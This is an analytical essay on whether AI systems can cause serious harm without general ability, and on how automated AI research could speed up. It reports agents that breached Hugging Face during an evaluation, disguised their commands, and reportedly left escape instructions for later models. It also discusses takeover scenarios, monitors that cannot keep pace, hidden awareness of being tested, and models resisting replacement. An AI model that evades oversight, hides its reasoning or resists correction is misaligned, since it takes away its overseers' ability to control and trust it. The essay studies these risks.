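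This account of their motives comes largely from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. They read the agents' written reasoning and found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised the commands they were running. The transcripts are still good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, because the disguises the investigators found were small and fairly obvious.

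The incident is also evidence for the premise about safeguards, because the same capability might have caused no incident with ordinary safeguards in place. OpenAI had switched off or left out several protections it uses in its products. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

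The agents were highly autonomous but had poor judgment, and the attack did not require the range of abilities that AGI would have. But they were not narrow systems. They read a research paper, divided up work and argued about tactics, all of which draw on broad training. By pooling discoveries and computing power, the group could do more than any single agent, so a test of one agent would have underestimated the danger.

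### Skilled users and laboratory work

A narrow tool can cause serious harm if the person using it supplies the breadth it lacks. The toxic-molecule software needed chemists to redirect it, and it would have needed more chemists to pick out a usable candidate and make it. Such tools mainly help people who already know a good deal, so fewer people could cause harm with them. This limit is weaker in computer security, where models now carry out long attacks with little help.

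Physical work is a more serious obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on the subject. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

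Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

With so few successes, this figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

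Other parts of the data look slightly better for AI. More of the people who had it succeeded at growing cells (69%, against 55% of those without it), and they tended to get further through each procedure even when they didn't finish. Across all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

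The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Later models are stronger, and a trained biologist would get more out of them than a novice would. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which somebody acting alone would have to obtain.

AISI's findings are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. AISI has also seen novices succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, since writing a feasible plan is different from carrying it out. AISI says that models far surpass PhD-level experts on its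 biology questions, but that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support such experts give.

So the need for physical work limits the argument in biology and chemistry, at least for novices, but it doesn't apply to harms that happen entirely inside computers.

### Lasting loss of control

Some of the harms people fear most are different because they involve AI systems permanently escaping human control. The agents in July escaped control for a while, but OpenAI stopped them soon after it noticed. To stay out of control, they would have had to hide, keep their access to computing power, and plan over months. To gain power over a country, they would presumably also need to understand institutions and influence people. Doing all this seems to require a system with broad abilities.

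Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the operation. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might come to control how it develops future systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems.

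Cotra's 50% is an impression, and she gives no way to measure the distance. She also says that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people. They might have succeeded if they had tried, or hiding might have been the difficult part. Each step in her scenario adds a requirement, and a group that could meet them all would have broad abilities, even if no single member did.

A system that was good only at AI research might still start the process by producing the broader models that the later steps require. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) treats rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities as a threshold that "may but need not coincide with research automation".

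### Which harms the argument covers

The argument is strongest for harms that take place within one domain and need no physical work, such as breaking into computer networks, stealing data and disrupting computer services. An attack on a hospital's or a power company's network could do great physical damage without the attacker building anything. The argument also covers a system that supplies one missing part to people who already have most of the skills and equipment for a chemical or biological weapon.

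The argument that a system can cause serious harm without being general is weaker for a novice who hopes to make a biological weapon, because so much depends on manual skill, materials and time. The argument doesn't cover gradual harms such as mass unemployment, which would require AI to do many people's jobs. It also doesn't cover a lasting takeover by AI, though harm from a system that is not general could be a first step towards one.

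The cases so far have also not caused severe harm. Nobody made the toxic molecules, AISI's networks were simulated, and the agents took limited data from Hugging Face. Predicting a catastrophe from these events requires extrapolation, though in computer security it now requires fairly little.

### Rules for general models and rules for single domains

The European Union's AI Act has a category of rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, but only if it is a general-purpose model.

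If a system can cause serious harm without being general, this category will miss some dangerous systems. The drug-discovery software wasn't general, and neither is a model that works only on genetic sequences. Other parts of the Act regulate narrow systems according to their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. But drug design is not one of the listed uses, and the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

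There are still good reasons to regulate by generality and computing power. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, whereas a dangerous skill may show up only in testing. A narrow model can cause harm, but a broad one can do so in more ways, including some that nobody has thought to test for.

Under their own policies, developers test one domain at a time, so they can match a restriction to the danger. For example, OpenAI could limit Astra's security abilities without withholding the rest of the model. But a company chooses which domains to test and judges its own results, and a rating can soon be out of date. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed within weeks because Anthropic had a newer version of the same model.

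Tests can also come too late, as when the agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cyber skills. OpenAI now says its safeguards against unauthorised actions by a model must cover development as well as release. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, so the definition would probably have excluded it despite its broad capabilities.

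## Why skill at AI research may matter more than breadth

A model that is good at breaking into networks can do great damage, but only through networks. Skill at AI research has no such limit, because AI research produces new AI systems, which may be able to do things that the system doing the research could not. For example, a system that knows no biology could in principle help train one that knows a great deal about it.

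The argument that this one skill matters more than breadth has four premises:

1. Designing and training AI systems is itself work that an AI system can do.
2. An AI system that does this work well will produce more capable AI systems.
3. The new systems can have a broader range of abilities than the one that built them.
4. The process can move faster than people can test the new systems, oversee the research or adapt their institutions.

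Together, the premises imply that a system limited to AI research could bring about the dangers people usually associate with general AI, even if it never became general itself. Premise 3 introduces breadth and premise 4 introduces danger, so someone could accept that AI research will soon be automated and still reject the conclusion.

### Where the argument came from

The first two premises go back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But his machine is general from the start, so his argument shows at most that general AI would be good at AI research. It doesn't cover a machine that is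 good at designing machines and poor at everything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, started from something much weaker. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: seed AI* (1999), he claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and stood by his definition of it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's *Seed AI* adds that such a program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond over many rounds of rewriting. It also calls the program an AGI, so even this version includes some generality. Today's models help write the code and practice tasks for a successor, which a separate training run then produces, but they don't rewrite themselves in this way.

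Premise 3 is clearest in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists six abilities that would each give an AI system great power, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. He singles out intelligence amplification, the ability to make AI systems more intelligent, because a system with that ability could use it to acquire the other five.

Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 about a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. He wanted to avoid arguments about AGI, since AI that could do all the work of science would transform the world whatever else it could do. PASTA covers every science, so it is much broader than AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that only AI research needs to be automated at first, because AI researchers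 can do their work entirely on computers and the resulting systems could then help automate everything else.

The case for premise 1 now draws on practice as well as theory. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) describes much of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and checking the results, and argues that models can already do part of this. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such models, but researchers from several backgrounds gave similar accounts at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In the workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) conclude from private conversations that heavy use of AI inside AI companies is real and not just marketing.

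### From AI research to other skills

Premise 3 doesn't require builders to have the skills they train into a system. AlphaGo's developers could not play go at its level, but they had a method for training it, and the rules of the game provided unlimited practice and a clear test of success. An automated researcher could likewise train its successors in skills it lacked, wherever it had a source of practice and a way to measure progress. One participant at the CSET workshop was already using his company's internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

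Most skills don't have rules and a score the way go does, and the workshop's participants disagreed about how much this matters. Some thought it was obvious that AI capable of AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to fall well short in other fields unless a company made a costly effort to collect data and adapt the system. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to two questions.

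A system's sample efficiency describes how much data it needs to learn a new task. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research but much less about farming, for example. OpenAI engineers have worked directly with farmers in Iowa as part of a project with the machinery maker John Deere. If automated researchers produced models that could learn a trade from a few examples, companies would have little need for such projects.

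It also matters how far a system can get by thinking alone. In many fields even the best experts have to try something, see what happens and use the result to plan the next attempt. Simulations and automated laboratories can speed this up, but nobody knows in how many fields they will work. If new models learn slowly or have to wait for real experiments, there will be a lag between automated research inside a company and large effects outside it, and governments could use that time to respond.

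Skills outside AI research could also lag and then improve suddenly because of the order in which companies work on them. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research. Because they work on this constantly, they leave few easy gains unused, and progress should be fairly steady. They have little reason to automate other work yet, except to earn or raise money. Once AI research is automated, they can quickly turn to other work, so a teacher or a novelist would see more abrupt change than an AI researcher.

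This partly supports premise 3, because it gives a reason to expect broad ability soon after automated research. But Paleka doesn't expect breadth to arrive by itself. Between 2019 and 2023, training on more text from the internet improved models' abilities in general. He thinks the missing abilities are more specialised and less related to one another, so companies will have to train many of them deliberately. His exception for money may also be larger than it sounds, because a company that needs revenue to pay for chips has a reason to make its models useful to teachers and accountants now.

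### Less time and less oversight

Toner and colleagues describe two ways automated research could make AI more dangerous. People would have less time to notice and respond to new capabilities, and they would understand and control less of the research that produced them. Competition would make both problems worse, because a company that paused for review could fall behind.

The shortage of time matters most where defences take longer to build than attacks. A software company with early access to a strong model can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the policy research organisation Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) doubt that the same approach would work against engineered viruses. They treat the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a large jump in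 cyber capability, and say that in the most worrying scenarios jumps of that size could come weekly or even daily.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a preprint that argues for taking automated research as a separate safety problem, estimates how much material people would have to oversee. Suppose a company runs 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens per second. In a day they produce

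$$10^4 \times 10^3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 10^{12} \text{ tokens}$$

A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read about $6 \times 10^8$ words a week, or roughly $10^8$ a day. If we count each word as one token, the machines write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

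The speed of 1,000 tokens per second comes from a demonstration by the chip maker Nvidia, and ordinary agents may be much slower. But even at a tenth of that speed, the output would be a thousand times too large to read. A better objection is that research managers have never followed every step of their staff's work. They judge a project by its results and a few conversations.

In the preprint's scenario, AI monitors would have to condense the output by a factor of about 10,000 before anyone saw it, and Lermen gives several reasons to worry about whether people could trust the summaries. People tend to stop checking an automated process after the first few rounds have gone well. A model's written reasoning helps monitors but can leave out important things. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, while probes of its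 internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. To improve efficiency, an automated researcher might also adopt designs that reason without readable text.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence on this point. OpenAI was slow to find out what its agents had done, although there were far fewer of them than in the estimate. But the investigators could interpret the agents' reasoning fairly easily once they looked, so the delay may have been due more to missing safeguards than to volume.

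Automated research might also improve capabilities faster than safety. A program can measure whether a model writes better code, but it is much harder to score whether a model is honest or would accept correction. Lermen argues that automated researchers will therefore make faster progress on capability than on alignment, and that oversight needs trustworthy AI monitors, which alignment research has yet to produce.

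One result suggests that the division is less sharp. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with similar time improved it by 23%. So automation can help with safety when a problem has a numerical score. The experiment doesn't show how well automation would do on questions without a score, such as what it means for a system to be aligned. Lermen considers such questions central.

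### Flaws passed to later models

When one model helps to train the next, a flaw in the first can affect the second. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, a forum essay on the future of language models, compares this to a game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. An AI system in the chain may have learned slightly wrong values or made a mistake.

Suppose that each generation of models passes on the intended goals with probability $p$, that failures are independent, and that nobody repairs them. The chance that the goals survive $n$ generations is then $p^n$, which is about 60% for $p = 0.95$ and $n = 10$. Assuming no repairs is pessimistic, because people or better tools could correct errors between generations. But a model with bad goals might try to prevent repairs, and fast research would leave people less time to make them.

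An AI system could also influence its successors on purpose. Fist and colleagues mention a report that an OpenAI model, during a test of its cyber skills, left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment. The contents and location of these notes are still unclear, so the report is weak evidence of intent. A model in charge of training its successor would have much better opportunities to influence it, for example by weakening a planned safeguard.

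The damage would be hard to undo if it reached a model far more capable than people. Today a company can return to an earlier model, retrain the new one or stop. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman model with the wrong goals might misrepresent them and prevent its own replacement, so it is unclear whether any of these options would remain. This is the most serious harm in the argument and the most speculative, because it requires premise 3 to hold to an extreme degree.

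### Power and secrecy inside one company

A company can use a new model for research before selling it. If each model speeds up work on the next, the company may gain more from keeping its best model private than from releasing it, and the gap between its internal systems and everyone else's could widen. Fist and colleagues think this could give a company great economic power or an advantage in fields such as cyber operations and persuasion. They support this with historical cases, including the Dutch East India Company's violent seizure of the nutmeg trade. These cases show that companies sometimes abuse an advantage, but they don't show that automated research would create one.

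Computing power could make the advantage last. According to Toner and colleagues, a company with more chips could run more copies of its automated researchers or run them faster. Open-weight models, which now trail the leading models by months, could fall further behind. Rules that rely on a small gap between open and closed models would then stop working.

Outsiders might not know this was happening. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise", in which research speeds up greatly inside a company with few visible effects until its systems start acting in the outside world. Disclosure laws would reveal only part of it. Fist and colleagues note that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had broken into other companies' systems.

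Even public releases might not make the change obvious. Hyperdimensional compares the public to someone at the roadside who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference in speed is huge, but both cars look extremely fast.

### Why the experts disagreed

Participants at the CSET workshop with firm views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues found that the camps often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. They set out four:

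| Picture | What AI automates | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | a growing share of the work, and eventually all of it | each improvement speeds up the next |
| Fizzle | a growing share of the work | the gains are too small to keep the process going, and capability levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | some kinds of work but not others | the remaining human work limits the pace |
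| Expanding pie | the existing work | progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human work |

In the first picture, AI might initially make research 20% more productive than it is with people alone, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive. In the Amdahl's law picture, AI might write all the code and run all the experiments, but people would still have to come up with new research programmes or operate the data centres. People also remain central in the expanding-pie picture, although their work keeps changing.

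More data might not settle which picture is right, because each camp can explain results that seem to favour the other. If models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, one person sees a lack of general intelligence and another sees poor software that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks each month, one person sees growing momentum. Another replies that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress only means they will sooner reach the tasks that are hard to describe and check.

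Planning makes up a small share of the work OpenAI's agents do. This could mean that planning is the obstacle that will hold everything back, or that it is the next thing to be automated.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI, since this would show how far managers trust its research judgement. If researchers kept having to move to new kinds of work that AI could not do, that would favour the expanding-pie picture. But both signs would appear only during the change, and the companies hold most of the relevant information. The report concludes that people may be unable to confirm or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

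### Research without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI research could be automated by dividing its many tasks among separate AI services, without one powerful agent that improves itself. One service might propose network designs, another might write training code and a third might test the results, each with a limited job and limited resources. People could combine these services to speed up AI development and eventually obtain almost any ability they wanted, including the ability to create new services. No single system would need general ability or long-term goals of its own.

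If Drexler is right, AI can automate research and produce a broad range of abilities without AGI, which is close to premises 1 to 3. His proposal mainly weakens a different part of the argument, the claim that automated research leads to a powerful agent with goals of its own. The AI services he describes could still improve too fast for outside testing, or give one company too much power.

He also described what companies could build, which may differ from what they choose to build. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a limited task too, so limits make a service safer only if the system stays within them or cannot get past them.

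### Value from broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. They believed that research and development accounts for less economic growth than people often assume, and that AI could do an enormous amount of other work. They also argued that research requires many different abilities, so an AI that could do all of it could also do many other jobs.

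If this is right, people would see AI take over much ordinary work before or around the time it fully automated research. There would then be less reason to fear a hidden change inside one company. An AI system that was good only at research would also be unlikely, although this depends on how much general ability research needs.

The point about economic value is weaker against the argument from danger. A skill can be dangerous even if it brings in little money, and companies may automate AI research to improve later models even when other uses would earn more now. Paleka's account of their priorities gives one reason to expect this. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore more relevant to who will feel the effects of AI first than to whether automated research would be safe.

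### A ceiling on current methods

Another objection is that AI may automate its own improvement without this leading to AGI. Most work on language models involves varying known techniques and checking whether a number has improved. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* explains how models might automate such work even if they had no talent for new ideas. If an agent got stuck, a program could detect this, discard the attempt and start another. Repeating this often enough could take current methods to their limit very quickly.

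The limit might be a very strange system. In the essay's example, it could complete familiar kinds of task that would take a person a thousand years, with a 50% success rate, yet fail at a simple subtraction or be unable to come up with a new idea. Faster research would reach this limit sooner but wouldn't raise it. Premise 2 would then hold only up to a point, and premise 3 would fail for skills that need something current methods can't teach.

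*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) similarly predicted that language models would level off short of AGI, citing the modest gains of xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Progress since then, including Astra's gains on ARC-AGI-3, counts against such an early plateau but doesn't rule out one at a higher level.

Mathematics is a difficult test for this view. Sol solved longstanding open problems, which looks like evidence of new ideas. But *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* allows for models that automate formal mathematics by recalling and combining far more known results than any person could, so its author could explain Sol's success the same way. Because the view is compatible with such a result, it needs a clear account of what would count as a new idea, and the author admits to having no precise definition.

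Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that gains from training on problems whose answers a program can check do not necessarily bring the other abilities a self-improving system would need. Many copies of the same model may also keep repeating the same ideas, whereas useful research needs variety.

One reply is that a system below the ceiling could still be dangerous. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* suggests that familiar skills, superhuman speed and billions of copies might be enough to defeat humanity, but considers this unlikely. It gives about 5% to the more dramatic versions of a future in which language models automate their own research without becoming AGI. It gives about 80% to futures in which they can't automate it or the result is disappointing. The remaining 15% goes to models that already are, or will become, generally intelligent.

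A second reply is that automated research could help people find better methods. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 refine existing methods and 200 look for new ones. AI that was useful only for coding and running experiments would help both groups, since both have to test their ideas. The 200 would still need good ideas, enough computing power and sometimes new data from the real world. But with the models' help, people could discover methods that the models could not find alone.

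Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, adds that companies could adopt a new method quickly. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up. Companies now have the computing power, so if someone invented a new method in 2030, they could use it to train very large models soon afterward. This is a good reason to expect a short delay after a discovery, but weaker evidence about when the discovery will happen.

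### Which claims have support

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Fist and colleagues examined three claims behind the employees' letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the ability to limit its speed is a good response.

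They conclude that the first claim is uncertain but has some empirical support, especially from measurements of software engineering. The evidence about research judgement is less clear. They find the other two claims harder to measure and more dependent on qualitative argument, but cannot rule them out.

On this judgement, premise 1 has the most support. Premise 2 has some, because models already help develop their successors, but it is unclear how much this speeds up progress. Anthropic's own measurements showed a new, steeper trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues also think that if chips ran short or new ideas became harder to find, full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. Gains in fields where results can be checked might not carry over to messier fields, which would undermine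 premise 3. Premise 4 has the least direct evidence because it depends on both the speed of progress and the breadth of the resulting capabilities.

Fist and colleagues still recommend preparing now, with measures that would have few downsides or bring other benefits if the risks turned out to be small. They propose that any pacing start with identifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or wider use of existing AI.

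## Whether automated research would speed itself up

In both the "explosion" and "fizzle" scenarios from the CSET workshop, AI takes over a growing share of AI research. The scenarios differ on whether each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Good's 1965 argument doesn't settle this, because a machine that can design a better machine might still take longer to produce each new design than the last.

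Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

### A simple feedback model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, begin with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

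To make this general, let $S$ be software efficiency and $C$ the cumulative research effort so far, both starting at 1. The model relates them by

$$S = C^{\,r}$$

where $r$, the returns to research effort, is the number of times $S$ doubles when $C$ doubles. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort they supply per unit of time is proportional to $S$. With suitable units of time,

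$$\frac{dC}{dt} = S = C^{\,r}$$

Doubling $S$ requires $C$ to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the previous one. Meanwhile the software supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last. For $r = 1.2$ this is about 0.89, so the doublings come faster and faster. For $r = 0.8$ it is about 1.19, and they come more and more slowly. At exactly $r = 1$ they take the same time forever, which is ordinary exponential growth.

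Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With $r = 1.2$, the times add up to $1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + \dots \approx 9.2$, so in the model, software doubles infinitely many times in just over nine months. That is impossible, so the model must stop working before then. With $r = 0.8$, software doubles almost seven times in the first year and about three times in the second. The first year's gain is more than a hundredfold, so a fizzle can still be fast at the start.

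The model treats $r$ as constant, although $r$ has to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run. It assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one working for ten months, when in practice they would duplicate some of each other's work. It assumes that AI does all the research, that new versions are available immediately, and that experiments never run short of computing power. $S$ also measures how much research the chips can do, which can increase through either more AI researchers or better ones. Eth and Davidson count a gain in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

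### Estimates of the returns to research

One can estimate $r$ before AI does the research, by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly human effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every year and cumulative effort doubles every two years, $r$ is 2. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
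| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by counting how many people published papers in the field, which ignores any change in their average ability. The figure for algorithms in general is even less reliable, because it divides a typical improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

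None of these figures is for language models. Eth and Davidson adjust them upwards by perhaps a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps another factor of two for gains in ability that efficiency figures miss. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew throughout the period behind the estimates and may explain some of the progress. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of that range. They put the chance of a software-only explosion at 30–60%, if hardware stayed fixed after full automation and nobody intervened to slow progress.

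I would not treat any of this as very precise, because the two upward adjustments and the downward one are all guesses, and each is large enough to change the answer.

The follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden, models in more detail the initial speed-up, how far software is from its limits, and how much effort is wasted when research is done in parallel. It draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues as the first paper, so the two are not independent evidence about $r$.

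### The time each round takes

An AI company that discovers a better training method has to train a new model before the discovery can help with further research. Large training runs take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and argues that most models of intelligence explosions neglect it. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, software can't improve without limit by any finite date, however large each improvement is.

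The same paper shows that the infinity in the simple model comes partly from its mathematical form. Written in terms of $S$ alone, the model is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r\,S^{\,2-1/r}$$

and the exponent is above 1 whenever $r$ is. Any power above 1 produces infinite growth in finite time. But if the right-hand side were $S \log S$, growth would outrun every exponential and still never reach infinity. The practical difference is small over the first few doublings, when a company or a government would have to react.

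Eth and Davidson reply that training could get shorter. If an improvement makes training 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a stronger model. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Even an unlimited number of runs would then fit within $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ months, or 8 months if each run took 75% as long as the last. But efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so progress accelerates less than $r$ alone would imply. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they acknowledge that shorter runs might be incompatible with continued acceleration.

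### Work that still needs people

The earlier formula for the gain from faster coding, $1/((1-f) + f/s)$, also applies to AI research as a whole if $f$ is the share of all the work that AI does $s$ times faster. With $f = 0.9$, research speeds up 5.3 times when $s = 10$ and 9.2 times when $s = 100$, and the speedup stays below 10 times however large $s$ is.

This is why breadth within AI research matters. Once a system does nine tenths of the work quickly, making it faster at that work adds little, but teaching it to do half of the remaining work raises the maximum overall speedup from 10 times to 20 times. A company would therefore gain more from a system that was adequate at every part of AI research, including choosing experiments and interpreting odd results, than from one that was brilliant at most parts and useless at the rest.

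The effect on the feedback loop is more drastic. If $f$ stays at 0.9 and the number of human researchers doesn't grow, the pace of research levels off at ten times the original. Cumulative effort then grows linearly, and each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r}$ times as long as the last, so progress slows for any value of $r$. A tenfold speed-up would still be an enormous change, but it would not cause further speed-ups.

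In reality $f$ would probably rise as AI improved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which better software gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When the software improves by 1%, that share shrinks by $\mu$%, where $\mu$ is a parameter of the model.

In the simple formula, that idea means the human-only share, $1-f$, shrinks in proportion to $S^{-\mu}$ as software efficiency $S$ rises. If AI work were otherwise unlimited, research would proceed at its ceiling pace, $1/(1-f)$, which would grow in proportion to $S^{\mu}$. Progress would then accelerate only if $r\mu$ were above 1. With $r = 1.2$, $\mu$ would have to exceed about 0.83, meaning each doubling of software efficiency would have to cut the human-only share by more than about 44%. Nobody has measured $\mu$ for AI research,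 and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

### Computing power for experiments

How serious a shortage of chips for testing ideas would be depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this with a standard formula from economics, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

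$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is the effective research effort, $K$ is computing power for research, $L$ is intellectual labour by people or AI, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. Take $\sigma = 0.5$ and equal weights. The formula becomes

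$$F = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}$$

If both inputs start at 1, $F$ is 1. As $L$ grows without limit and $K$ stays at 1, $F$ approaches 2. Unlimited AI labour can at most double the output. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Labour, with computing power fixed at 1 | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

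Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be too high to matter. With equal weights and $\sigma = 0.9$, the ceiling is 512 times the starting output.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that $r$ exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing. An explosion would then require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could have started one on its own, which they find fairly implausible.

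They estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power and research labour are easy to swap, the companies should have bought much more computing power per employee. On this reading of the data, $\sigma$ is 2.58, and research labour can replace computing power quite easily.

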